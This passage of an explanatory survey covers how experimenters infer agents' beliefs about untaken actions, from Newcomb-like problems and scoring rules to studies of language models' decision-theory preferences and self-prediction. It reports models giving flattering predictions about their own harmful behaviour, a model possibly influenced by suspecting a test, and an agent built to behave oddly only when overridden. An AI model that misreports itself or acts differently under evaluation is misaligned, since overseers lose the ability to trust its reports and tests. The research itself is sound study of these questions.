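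The same threshold can still have several explanations. A causal agent that believed it would be fined 10 for taking both boxes would expect 5 from doing so, so it would switch at the same bonus as the evidential agent. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can also raise the large prize from 10 to 20. The evidential agent thinks it would forfeit the prize by taking both boxes, so its threshold rises to 15. The causal agent thinks it would keep the prize and pay the fine, so its threshold stays at 5. But a causal agent that believes taking both boxes empties the opaque box would match the evidential agent whatever the size of the prize.

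A bonus may also change the belief it is supposed to measure. If the waiter offered the diner 50 dollars to try the fish, she might reasonably suspect that something was wrong with it.

### A bonus in the five-and-ten problem

The proof-searching agent and a learner that believes the ten pays 0 both always take the five. The experimenter offers each of them a bonus of b dollars for taking the ten.

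The learner compares 5 with 0 + b and switches once the bonus exceeds 5. The proof-searching agent doesn't switch at any bonus. Demski and Garrabrant don't discuss bonuses, but their argument can be extended to cover them, given these assumptions:

- The bonus is part of the universe's program, which now outputs 10 + b if the agent outputs 10. The agent knows this program.
- The payoffs that the agent considers in its proofs still include 0 and 5. They may also include 10 + b.
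- The agent still takes the five whenever it proves that the five pays more, and it searches for long enough.

The agent then still finds the spurious proof and takes the five, even if the bonus is a million dollars. The bonus could affect only the part of the proved sentence about the ten, "A = 10 → U = 0", and that part is true because the agent doesn't output 10, whatever the universe would have paid for it. This result depends on the first assumption. If the agent proved something only about the bills and then added the bonus to the ten's payoff itself, it would take the ten once the bonus reached 5, provided the formal system proves only truths.

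Lowering the smaller prize to 0, by contrast, stops the spurious proof from working. That proof works only while the five pays more than the lowest payoff on the agent's list, which is 0. If the experimenter charges 5 dollars for taking the five, it pays 0 overall. To take it, the agent would need to prove that 0 is more than some other payoff on the list, but none is lower. If the formal system proves only truths, the agent takes the ten.

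| | Bonus for taking the ten | Charge for taking the five |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that believes the ten pays 0 | Switches above 5 | Switches above 5 |
| Proof-searching agent | Never switches | Switches at 5 |
| Machine built to take the five | Never switches | Never switches |

The charge reveals the lowest number on the proof-searching agent's list. An experimenter who used only the charge might mistake that number, 0, for the value the agent places on the ten. If the list also included −100, the agent would keep taking the five until the charge reached 105 dollars.

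No experimenter can try every bonus, so the claim that an agent never switches is an inference. A learner that valued the ten at −1,000 dollars would refuse every bonus up to 1,005 dollars, and over that range it would look like the proof-searching agent.

### Tests that teach

Many learners can't process announcements. The two-boxing learner with a stored estimate of 4 for one-boxing revises its estimates only after receiving rewards, and it never receives a bonus for one-boxing because it never one-boxes. But the experimenter can lower the reward for two-boxing, and the learner will then revise its estimate for two-boxing.

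Suppose the learner's estimate for two-boxing has settled at 5, its learning rate is 0.1, and the experimenter cuts the payoff from 5 to 3. The estimate falls to 4.8 after one round, 4.62 after two and 4.06 after six, and the learner still takes both boxes. After the seventh round the estimate is 3.96, and the learner takes only one box. An experimenter who knows the learning rule can infer that the stored estimate for one-boxing is between 3.96 and 4.06.

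The test has also changed the learner. The predictor knows the learner's policy and now predicts one-boxing, so the learner receives 10 the first time it takes one box, and its estimate for one-boxing rises to 4.6. Its estimate for two-boxing stays at 3.96 even after the experimenter restores the old payoff. The learner therefore takes one box forever, although it would always have taken both without the test.

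If the learner is a program, the experimenter can avoid this by testing a copy and leaving the original alone. A *frozen copy*, whose learning is switched off, shows how the learner would currently act in any situation, and the experimenter can test it repeatedly without teaching it anything. The test above relied on the learner revising its estimate, so it needs a copy that still learns, which the experimenter discards afterwards.

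*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same difficulty in environments that react to what an agent would do in hypothetical circumstances. Training the real agent on a hypothetical history would alter its memory, and rewinding the environment wouldn't help because the agent would remember the first run. The environments therefore train and query separate copies of the agent.

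One of these environments is a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is a copy of the player with the same training. Standard reinforcement learning agents quickly learned to take one box.

Copies are useful only if they behave like the original. Alexander and colleagues require any two copies with the same training to act identically within a run, which usually means giving them the same random numbers. They also warn against using the method on agents that can influence their own copies, for instance by writing to a shared file. Human participants can't be copied, so an experimenter who wants an untaught participant has to find a new person and assume they are similar to the original participant.

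### Removing or overriding the choice

If the kitchen ran out of lamb and the diner ordered fish instead of pasta, her waiter would learn that she ranked fish above pasta. An experimenter can work out an agent's full ranking of n actions from n − 1 menus by removing the favourite each time. But the ranking doesn't show how much more the agent values one action than another. If there are only two actions, removing one forces the agent to take the other, so the experimenter learns nothing from that choice about what the agent expected.

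An override also forces an action, but the experimenter watches what the agent does next. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) used this method on two agents in a simulated maze. A patch of grass or sand at the start showed which of two exits held a reward, and the agents could see only one square around them. One agent had internal memory and the other did not, yet both reached the correct exit at least 97% of the time.

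The researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall when it was partway along the corridor. The agent with a memory still reached the correct exit 99.6% of the time. The agent without a memory did so in 10.7% of runs with one cue and 0.4% with the other. It had been keeping track of where the reward was by walking along one wall, and the push destroyed that record. The two agents had behaved almost identically until the researchers put them in positions they would not have reached on their own.

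An override can also show which of two causal explanations is more likely. In another experiment, two agents always moved at the same time, and one usually copied the other. Based on observation alone, each was equally likely to be the leader. When the researchers forced the red agent to go left and the blue agent went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 82%.

An experimenter who overrides an agent's choice may learn little about its beliefs from what it does next. Alexander and colleagues describe a modified agent that checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If it finds one it would not have taken, it repeats its first action from then on. In ordinary use it behaves exactly like the unmodified agent, because it never finds such an action. An experimenter who overrode its choice would see it repeat one action for the rest of the test, whatever it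 expected the forced action to lead to.

In Newcomb-like problems, overriding the learner's choice has the same limitation as a random trial, because a forced act may not bring the reward the learner would get if it habitually acted that way.

### Asking for every choice in advance

Economists often have participants decide beforehand what they would do in each possible situation. In this *strategy method*, a responder in a bargaining game states a reply to every possible offer. The experimenter then reveals the actual offer and carries out the matching reply. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) traces the idea to the economist Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1967 as an improvement on asking participants to write down the reasons for their choices.

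The strategy method is most useful for situations that seldom occur. In one game that Brandts and Charness describe, the first player could either accept 550 units for each player or let the second player choose between two other divisions. Only 5 of 66 first players let the second player choose. Direct play would therefore have produced five choices by second players, while the strategy method produced 66.

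In theory, people should choose the same way in direct play as under the strategy method, where they decide in advance. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons and found no difference in 16, a difference in 4 and mixed results in 9. People punished others less when they decided in advance. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants punished opponents who had deceived them 56% of the time in direct play but 28% with the strategy method. In another experiment, where punishment was cheap, the rates were 42% and 0%. The survey also found that every effect of changing the game that appeared with the strategy method also appeared in direct play, so the strategy method may be more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring how often people do something.

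In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger explain one source of bias. The two methods are equivalent in terms of money, but people also care about other things, and their decision for one situation may affect how they feel about another. For example, someone who has already promised to reward generous offers may feel freer to punish mean ones. A companion paper, *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*, argues that the methods are equivalent if the payoffs under one are a rescaled and shifted version of those under the other.

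A participant using the strategy method still makes only one choice in each situation, so the method doesn't directly reveal what they think of the alternatives. But experimenters can combine it with the bonus test. They ask the participant to choose an action for each of several bonuses, pick one bonus at random, and carry out the choice made for it. This shows the bonus at which the participant would switch, without having them play repeatedly and learn from the results.

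In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter who asks for a commitment before the predictor makes its forecast will find no difference between a causal agent and an evidential one. A causal agent that commits this early can influence the forecast, so it expects 10 from committing to one box and 5 from committing to both. It therefore commits to one box, as an evidential agent does. If the predictor has already filled the boxes, the causal agent commits to taking both.

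An experimenter can get the same information from a program by running a frozen copy of it in every situation. The copy faces each situation, so it doesn't have to predict how it would respond.

### When the experimenter can't rerun the agent

Sometimes the experimenter has only one record of an agent's behaviour and no copy of the agent to test. Déletang and colleagues studied this case with two rooms, each containing a red pill and a green pill. One room, chosen at random, is open, and an unknown agent goes in and takes the red pill. The experimenter wants to know which pill it would have taken if the other room had been open.

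An experimenter with access to the agent and a simulator could reset the run, open the other room and watch. Without that access, Déletang and colleagues relied on a *reference population*, a set of similar agents. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. After it took the red pill, the probability that it was a red-collecting agent was 99.6%, and the probability that it would also have taken the red pill in the other room was 99.2%.

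The answer depends heavily on the population. If a third, equally common type took the red pill in the first room and the green pill in the second, the observation would fit that type as well as it fits the red-collecting type, and the probability of red in the second room would drop to about 50%. Déletang and colleagues conclude that counterfactual claims about a particular agent are meaningful only with a suitable reference population. They also acknowledge that no experiment can check such claims.

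This applies to many claims about decision theories. If an observer sees a learner one-box once and says it would have taken both boxes against a weaker predictor, that claim depends on assumptions about what kinds of learners exist and how common each is.

### Limits that remain after every action has been tried

Testing has limits even if the learner has tried every action and knows exactly what each leads to. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer could predict in that case about the learner's choices in a new environment.

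Their agent has an internal causal model and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility, which it calculates as though something outside had set the decision. Utility, written Y, is between 0 and 1. The observer knows how often each result follows each decision in the training environment. The main assumption, called *grounding*, is that the agent's beliefs about these results are correct:

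P̂(V | do(d)) = P(V | do(d)) for every decision d

P̂ is the agent's probability, P is the true one, and V stands for all the variables in the model. A grounded agent therefore has no false beliefs about the training environment, even about decisions it no longer takes.

The observer wants to know what the agent will do after an outside change fixes some variable Z at the value z. They can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d looks better to the agent in every model that fits the training data. Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for this. If the agent has no information about the individual case when it decides, the condition becomes

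P_d(z) · E_d[Y | z] − { P_d*(z) · E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z) } > 0

where the subscripts show which decision the agent took in training. The first term is the lowest value that d could have. It counts the cases where Z already equalled z, and assumes that d would have a utility of 0 in all the others. The terms in braces give the highest value that d* could have, because they assume a utility of 1 in those other cases. If d still comes out ahead, no grounded agent will choose d*. If no alternative to d* passes the test, the observer can't rule d* out.

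The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The AI's operators want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to this level. The data don't show how well either treatment would work at this level for the other 60% of patients.

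| | Success already observed at this level | Worst case for all patients | Best case for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

In the AI's model, treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Neither lower bound is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the training data perfectly but differ on which treatment is better. In one, treatment 1 succeeds with 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 with 20%. In the other, treatment 0 succeeds with 80% and treatment 1 with 40%.

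The observer could make a prediction if more of the training patients had had the relevant blood pressure. Suppose a share p of them had it and the success rates stayed the same. The advantage of treatment 1 would then be at least p − (0.5p + 1 − p) = 1.5p − 1, which is positive if p is above two thirds. Evidence from several training environments can also narrow the bounds.

If the AI learns that something about a variable has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision (Theorem 3). The lower bound on every advantage is −1, the worst possible, whatever the training data were. Partial information about the change can tighten these bounds. In another version of the example, the AI moves to a group of older patients, 90% of whom have the relevant blood pressure. The lower bound on the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then −0.55, while the bound for the reverse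 comparison is still −1.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's probabilities may be wrong by a total of up to 0.1, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 widen to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues a substitute for the intended goal, the bounds depend on how closely the two goals are related. If nothing is known about that relationship, the AI's behaviour provides no evidence about which treatment it will prefer.

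These results all assume that the training data cover every decision. Bellot and colleagues note that this assumption rules out an agent that always followed a fixed, deterministic policy, but may be reasonable for one that explored before settling on a policy. A learner with untaken actions is harder to predict. If the AI had never tried treatment 1, it might expect the treatment to succeed with anywhere from none to all of the new patients. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 would then be 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 instead of −0.4.

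The framework also assumes that the agent evaluates its decisions causally, so the observer is uncertain about the agent's model but not about its decision rule. An observer who also had to consider evidential agents would have at least as many explanations to choose from.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Experiments that give each person only one treatment can't settle beliefs about what would have happened to the same person under different circumstances. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that regards a decision as fair if the person's expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group. The *fairness gap* is the difference between the outcomes the AI expects in the counterfactual and actual cases.

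Suppose that members of a group have an average outcome of 0.7. The AI's model may imply that they would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 as members of the other group, so the gap (this hypothetical average minus the actual one) is between −0.7 and 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes 0. An observer therefore can't conclude from the AI's behaviour that it considers its decisions either unfair or roughly fair.

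An experimenter can learn somewhat more about perceived harm from the AI's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming a patient if the patient would have done better on the alternative. In the medical example, treatment 0 succeeds with 40% of the training patients and treatment 1 with 60%. The AI may believe that treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who does well on treatment 0 also does well on treatment 1. Or it may believe that the patients who do well on treatment 0 are exactly the 40% for whom treatment 1 fails. The overall success rates imply only that the AI thinks treatment 1 harms between 0 and 40% of patients.

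### Recovering a model from many goals

An observer can learn much more if they can give the agent new goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good at achieving enough different goals, its choices reveal how its environment works.

Say the experimenter wants to know the probability p that action a leads from situation s to situation s′. They give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

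- press the left button, then try a in situation s a hundred times and reach s′ at most k times
- press the right button, then try a in situation s a hundred times and reach s′ more than k times

The agent's first press shows which outcome it thinks is more likely. It should press the right button if k is low and the left button if k is high. If it changes from right to left when k reaches 30, the experimenter can estimate that p is about 0.3. As in the bonus test, the experimenter varies a number until the agent's choice changes, but this test measures a probability instead of a reward.

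The theorem gives a limit on the error. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on every goal with up to n steps, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With p = 0.3, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one, the error is at most 9.2 points. The bound shrinks as the goals get longer.

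To be competent at all these goals, the agent must take any action that a goal calls for, so it takes every action under at least one goal. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals concerning the next step, an experimenter can't infer anything about the probabilities from its policy, because the same policy can be optimal whatever they are.

An experiment tested a version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agent became able to achieve longer goals.

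The theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes the agent is competent. A learner with a false belief about an action it avoids would fail at goals that require the action. Richens and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which the agent only has to act nearly optimally by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then returns the agent's beliefs, true or false. For example, a learner that wrongly believed that action a never leads to s′ would press the left button even when k was 0, and the experimenter would learn of the belief before the learner had tried the action.

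*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't observe everything. For random agents, the result requires δ to be below one half. An agent that chose a button by flipping a coin, and then did its best, would succeed at least half as often as the best agent on every goal of this kind, but its choice of button would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement of the theorem suggests.

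These theorems assume that an action's effects depend only on the action and the situation, and don't change over time. They therefore don't cover Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on the agent's policy.

### Preferences over interventions

Economists have long tried to infer beliefs from preferences. Halpern and Piermont (2024) do this for causal beliefs in *Subjective Causality*. They consider a person who can compare every possible intervention on a set of variables, such as "set the interest rate to 5%" or "set the interest rate to 5% and unemployment to 4%". If the person is indifferent between these two, we can infer that they believe an interest rate of 5% would lead to unemployment of 4% anyway.

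The interventions can also be conditional, in the form "if this is true, do A; otherwise, do B". Halpern and Piermont prove that a person can be represented as maximising expected utility according to some causal model if and only if their preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires the person to believe that causation is never circular, and another that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.

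The causal model is unique only if the person cares enough about the results. In the example above, indifference could also mean that the person doesn't care about unemployment. If a player doesn't care what colour the boxes are, their preferences won't reveal whether they think their choice affects the colour. *Causality* (Schenone, 2018) proves a related theorem, that preferences satisfying certain axioms determine a unique diagram of what the person thinks causes what.

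The method requires an enormous range of choices. With three two-valued variables, a basic intervention can leave each variable alone or set it to either value, which gives 3³ = 27 basic interventions. A conditional intervention assigns one of these to each of the eight possible states of the variables, so there are 27⁸, or about 280 billion, conditional interventions. Many would be hard to offer in an experiment, such as making the predictor expect one-boxing when the player is going to take both boxes.

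A few of these comparisons could still help in Newcomb's problem. Against a reliable predictor, an evidential agent prefers to take one box, and so does a causal agent whose model mistakenly includes an arrow from its act to the prediction. The experimenter asks each agent what it would prefer if the opaque box were full to begin with, and if it were empty.

| | Box full to begin with | Box empty to begin with | Contents unknown |
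|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent | Both boxes (15 against 10) | Both boxes (5 against 0) | One box |
| Causal agent with the mistaken arrow | One box (10 against 5) | One box (10 against 5) | One box |

The evidential agent takes the contents as given, so it prefers two-boxing whether the box is full or empty. The mistaken causal agent thinks its act would change the prediction and therefore the contents, so it always prefers one-boxing. The evidential agent's preferences violate Halpern and Piermont's cancellation axiom, so no causal model of the kind they study can explain its choices. Under this axiom, someone who prefers two-boxing both when the box is full and when it is empty can't prefer one-boxing when they don't know which it is. For the comparison to work, the experimenter must ask about preferences after the predictor has made its forecast, because a commitment that the predictor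 could foresee might affect what it puts in the box.

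## Can the missing beliefs be read from the agent's answers or its internals?

An experimenter who can inspect an agent's program or ask it questions may not need to infer its beliefs from its choices. Inspection works only if the program contains a belief about the untaken action, and some kinds of learner have none. Questions work only if the agent answers accurately, and training may never have rewarded it for doing so.

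### What different learners store

A value-based learner is the easiest to inspect, because it stores an estimate for every action. The two-boxing learner's estimate of 4 for one-boxing is stored at a known place in its memory. An experimenter can also edit a copy of the learner to confirm that the estimate affects its choices. If the estimate for two-boxing is 5 and the experimenter changes the 4 to 5.5, the copy takes one box in the next round.

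Reading a learner's stored value for an action doesn't show whether it is a causal or an evidential estimate, because that depends on the data it was learned from. Suppose a learner stores 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. It could have averaged the winnings of earlier players who faced an accurate predictor, which would make the values evidential. Or it could have learned them in a game where an assistant fills the opaque box after seeing the player's choice. The choice would then determine the contents, and the values would be causal. In both cases the learner stores the same values and takes one box.

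In notes on decision theory and reinforcement learning, the blogger faabian compares EDT to the family of algorithms that learn from a fixed log, and CDT to the family that explores. faabian describes these ideas as less well researched, and the comparison with CDT fails, as explained earlier, if a predictor can foresee the random trials.

A *policy-gradient* learner stores no estimate for any action. It stores the probabilities of its actions, or numbers that determine them. After each round, it makes the action it has just taken more likely if the reward was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse. Suppose such a learner one-boxes with probability p in the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use. Its average reward, 5 + 5p, rises at a rate of 5 as p increases. But the usual method of adjusting p treats the reward for each action as fixed, so it estimates the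 rate as the reward for one-boxing minus the reward for two-boxing,

10p − (10p + 5) = −5

and the learner moves towards two-boxing. As faabian explains, a corrected version called the performative policy gradient adds a term for the environment's response to the policy. That term is 10 here, which turns −5 into 5.

After long training, the uncorrected learner might take both boxes 99.9% of the time, as a causal agent would. Its memory contains that probability but no estimate of what one-boxing would pay. The probability doesn't encode such an estimate either, since the learner would also have approached 100% if two-boxing had paid 500 more instead of 5 more. Many policy-gradient learners store an estimate of the usual reward for comparison, but it covers the situation as a whole, not each action. Saying that such a learner follows CDT can therefore only mean that its choices match CDT's.

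A *planner* stores a model of the world and calculates an action's value when needed. An experimenter can have it evaluate an untaken action and get a value that wasn't already in its memory. If the model includes an accurate predictor, conditioning on the act favours one-boxing and intervening on it favours two-boxing. Since the model can produce both results, the experimenter has to find out which calculation the planner uses when it chooses, which is specified in its code.

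Even then, the results describe only the planner's model. Sjölander distinguishes the expected utility that an agent's model assigns to an action from the average utility agents actually get when they take it. If no agent ever takes the action, there is no actual average for the model's estimate to match.

A *language model*, a neural network that writes text, fits none of these descriptions neatly. Developers train it to predict text, then reward it for good replies, often with policy-gradient methods, so it has no table of action values to read. But it can write out a calculation before it chooses, as a planner does, and people can ask it about actions it hasn't taken.

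### Rewarding honest forecasts

One way to get accurate answers is to pay for them. A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the probability they stated and what then happened. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) defines a rule as strictly proper if reporting anything other than one's true beliefs lowers one's expected score. One such rule pays

1 + log₂(probability given to what happened)

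A forecast of 50% always scores 0. A confident forecast scores nearly 1 if it is right and can score far below 0 if it is wrong.

This stops working when the forecasts determine what happens. Suppose a manager asks a forecaster how likely each of two plans is to succeed, and always tries the plan with the higher forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls this the MAX rule. The forecaster believes plan A has a 10% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance.

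- If she reports both beliefs honestly, the manager tries B, and her expected score is 0.03.
- If she reports 10% for A and 5% for B, the manager tries A, and her expected score is 0.53.

She benefits from lying because she can confidently predict that A will fail but is unsure about B. Nobody tries B, so no result ever counts against her 5% forecast. The rich trader in Garrabrant's market was protected in the same way, because the market refunds bets about actions that aren't taken.

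Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that common scoring rules give bad incentives under the MAX rule. In 2011, Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues proved that a *decision market*, in which several forecasters trade on what would follow from each action, can guarantee honest forecasts about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen.

For example, the manager could try the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of choosing the plan he tried. The probabilities then cancel out, so her expected payment is the sum of her expected scores for the two plans. This is 0.53 + 0.03 = 0.56 if she reports honestly, but 0.53 − 1.62 = −1.09 if she reports 5% for B, because the manager will sometimes try B and score that forecast.

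Dividing by the probability is the same correction as importance weighting, and it becomes unstable in the same way. If B had a 0.1% chance of selection, the forecaster would lose 322 points for an honest forecast of 60% if the manager tried B and it failed. The manager also has to try the worse plan sometimes, which in the 90/10 example lowers his chance of success from 60% to 55%. To avoid these problems, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of an observable proxy for the outcome. The manager can then always choose the plan that looks best, but he has to trust that the proxy is a good guide to plans he never tries.

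A learner's report of what it expects from untaken actions is harder to check than its claim about what it would *choose* in a different situation, because a developer can test the claim by running a copy of the learner in that situation. Most tests of what language models know about themselves use questions about choices, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether a model's beliefs about the results of untaken actions are accurate.

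### Knowing the theories and preferring one

In 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors published a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Its *capability* questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario, have correct answers. Its *attitude* questions ask what the model itself would do or which view it favours. In the study, models with higher capability scores were also more likely to favour EDT's answers over CDT's.

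The dataset, now called DTBench, contains 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. The best models can therefore identify what the theories recommend, but it remains unclear which theory, if any, they follow.

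Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, repeats the 2024 finding with newer models. It adds that the same models agreed with EDT more often when they had more computing time to think. But the reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote out suggests a different interpretation. In 102 transcripts, the model explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend:

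| Mythos 5's conclusion | Transcripts | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Functional decision theory agrees with EDT | 90 | The answer both theories favour, every time |
| Functional decision theory disagrees with EDT and agrees with CDT | 12 | Functional decision theory's answer, 10 times |

One of the 12 cases concerns a possible scandal that would cost the agent 150 million dollars, and a letter from a perfect predictor. The agent receives the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay 100 million, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse to pay. Paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends it. But paying can't prevent a scandal, and Mythos 5 rejected EDT's answer. Anthropic concludes that its models may be moving towards functional decision theory, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions. It also notes that the model's suspicion that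 this was a test may have influenced it.

The attitude questions were written to separate EDT from CDT, so a high EDT score can't show whether a model prefers EDT or a similar theory. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, the benchmark's creators agree that the correlation fits functional decision theory about equally well, and point out that some questions measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a new agent will learn to behave more like CDT than EDT. The model answered "no" all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could easily give it too.

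Adding a different kind of problem helps a little. The *Smoking Lesion* has the same structure as the parasite and kitten example. A hidden condition causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking, and on a simple reading EDT recommends abstaining. An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that leading models one-box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in this one. Functional decision theory recommends both one-boxing and smoking. However, defenders of EDT usually deny that it recommends abstaining in realistic versions, and if they are right, EDT also fits both choices.

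### Choosing in a game

A model may also state a preference that it doesn't act on. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that people's stated preferences differ systematically from those they show in their choices, and that the same may be true of AI systems. Its experiments therefore had twenty models carry out the tasks they chose.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models choose an action in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level. With no mention of similarity, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With it, the results varied:

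- Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, but stopped cooperating at the highest levels.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random, though it cooperated slightly more as similarity rose.

The models' written reasoning often matched their choices. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision maker whom it couldn't influence, which is CDT's argument for defecting. Across the models, the argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as the similarity score rose. Self-interest was an important consideration throughout, and concern for the other player's payoff was mostly absent.

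The similarity score at which a model switches to cooperation still doesn't identify its beliefs. In the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose a model treats the similarity score b as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. It also has to assume what the other player does otherwise. If it assumes the other player defects, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate when b is above 0.5. If it assumes the other player does the opposite, defecting is worth b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, and the threshold rises to 0.75. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was more common.

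Some results are hard to explain as a calculation of this kind. Three models cooperated at least some of the time when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but listed its value as unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that represented only random noise.

### Can a model predict its own choices?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an early experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which suggests that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. An earlier study by Laine and colleagues, closer to the question of decision theories, gave models scenarios where two decision rules could apply equally well and asked which one they would use. Several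 models predicted their own outputs fairly well, but all of them did only slightly better than chance at predicting the rule.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a larger test with stricter controls. They measured how twelve models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, with a separate rate for each of many school and university subjects. The models then had to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between predictions and behaviour would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that the predictions were no help.

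| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
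| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general. Similarity between the models doesn't explain this, because in some evaluations most of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model. The most advanced models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves. When they saw only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

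The study did find a little information that was missing from other models' behaviour. After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for that behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what it did. They caution that this could come from reading the questions carefully, without any self-knowledge.

A model can also describe its behaviour by saying what would have changed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The models then had to alter the case so that they would have predicted the opposite. The researchers had already collected each model's prediction for every possible case, so they could check whether the altered case would change its answer and whether a smaller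 alteration would have been enough.

When the models could make any change, their altered cases usually reversed the prediction, with an average success rate of 97% on the income task. But the changes were much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change in under 3% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, this figure rose to 15%, but success on the income task fell to 36% because the changes were usually too small.

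Mayne and colleagues read thirty samples of one model's reasoning and found none in which the model tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on the house-price task only from 21% to 23%. They note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation, so training does little to encourage this skill.

### Do the answers reveal the beliefs behind an action?

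*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* provides the best evidence that a model's stated views are connected to its choices. The experiment changed Kimi K2.6's choices by training it on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the researchers collected sixteen responses and graded each by its average score against the other fifteen.

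If eight of the sixteen cooperate, each cooperator faces seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages (7 − 8)/15 = −0.07. Each defector faces eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 16/15 = 1.07. Training strengthens responses that score above the group's average, so the model learned to defect, although it would have earned more if all its copies had cooperated.

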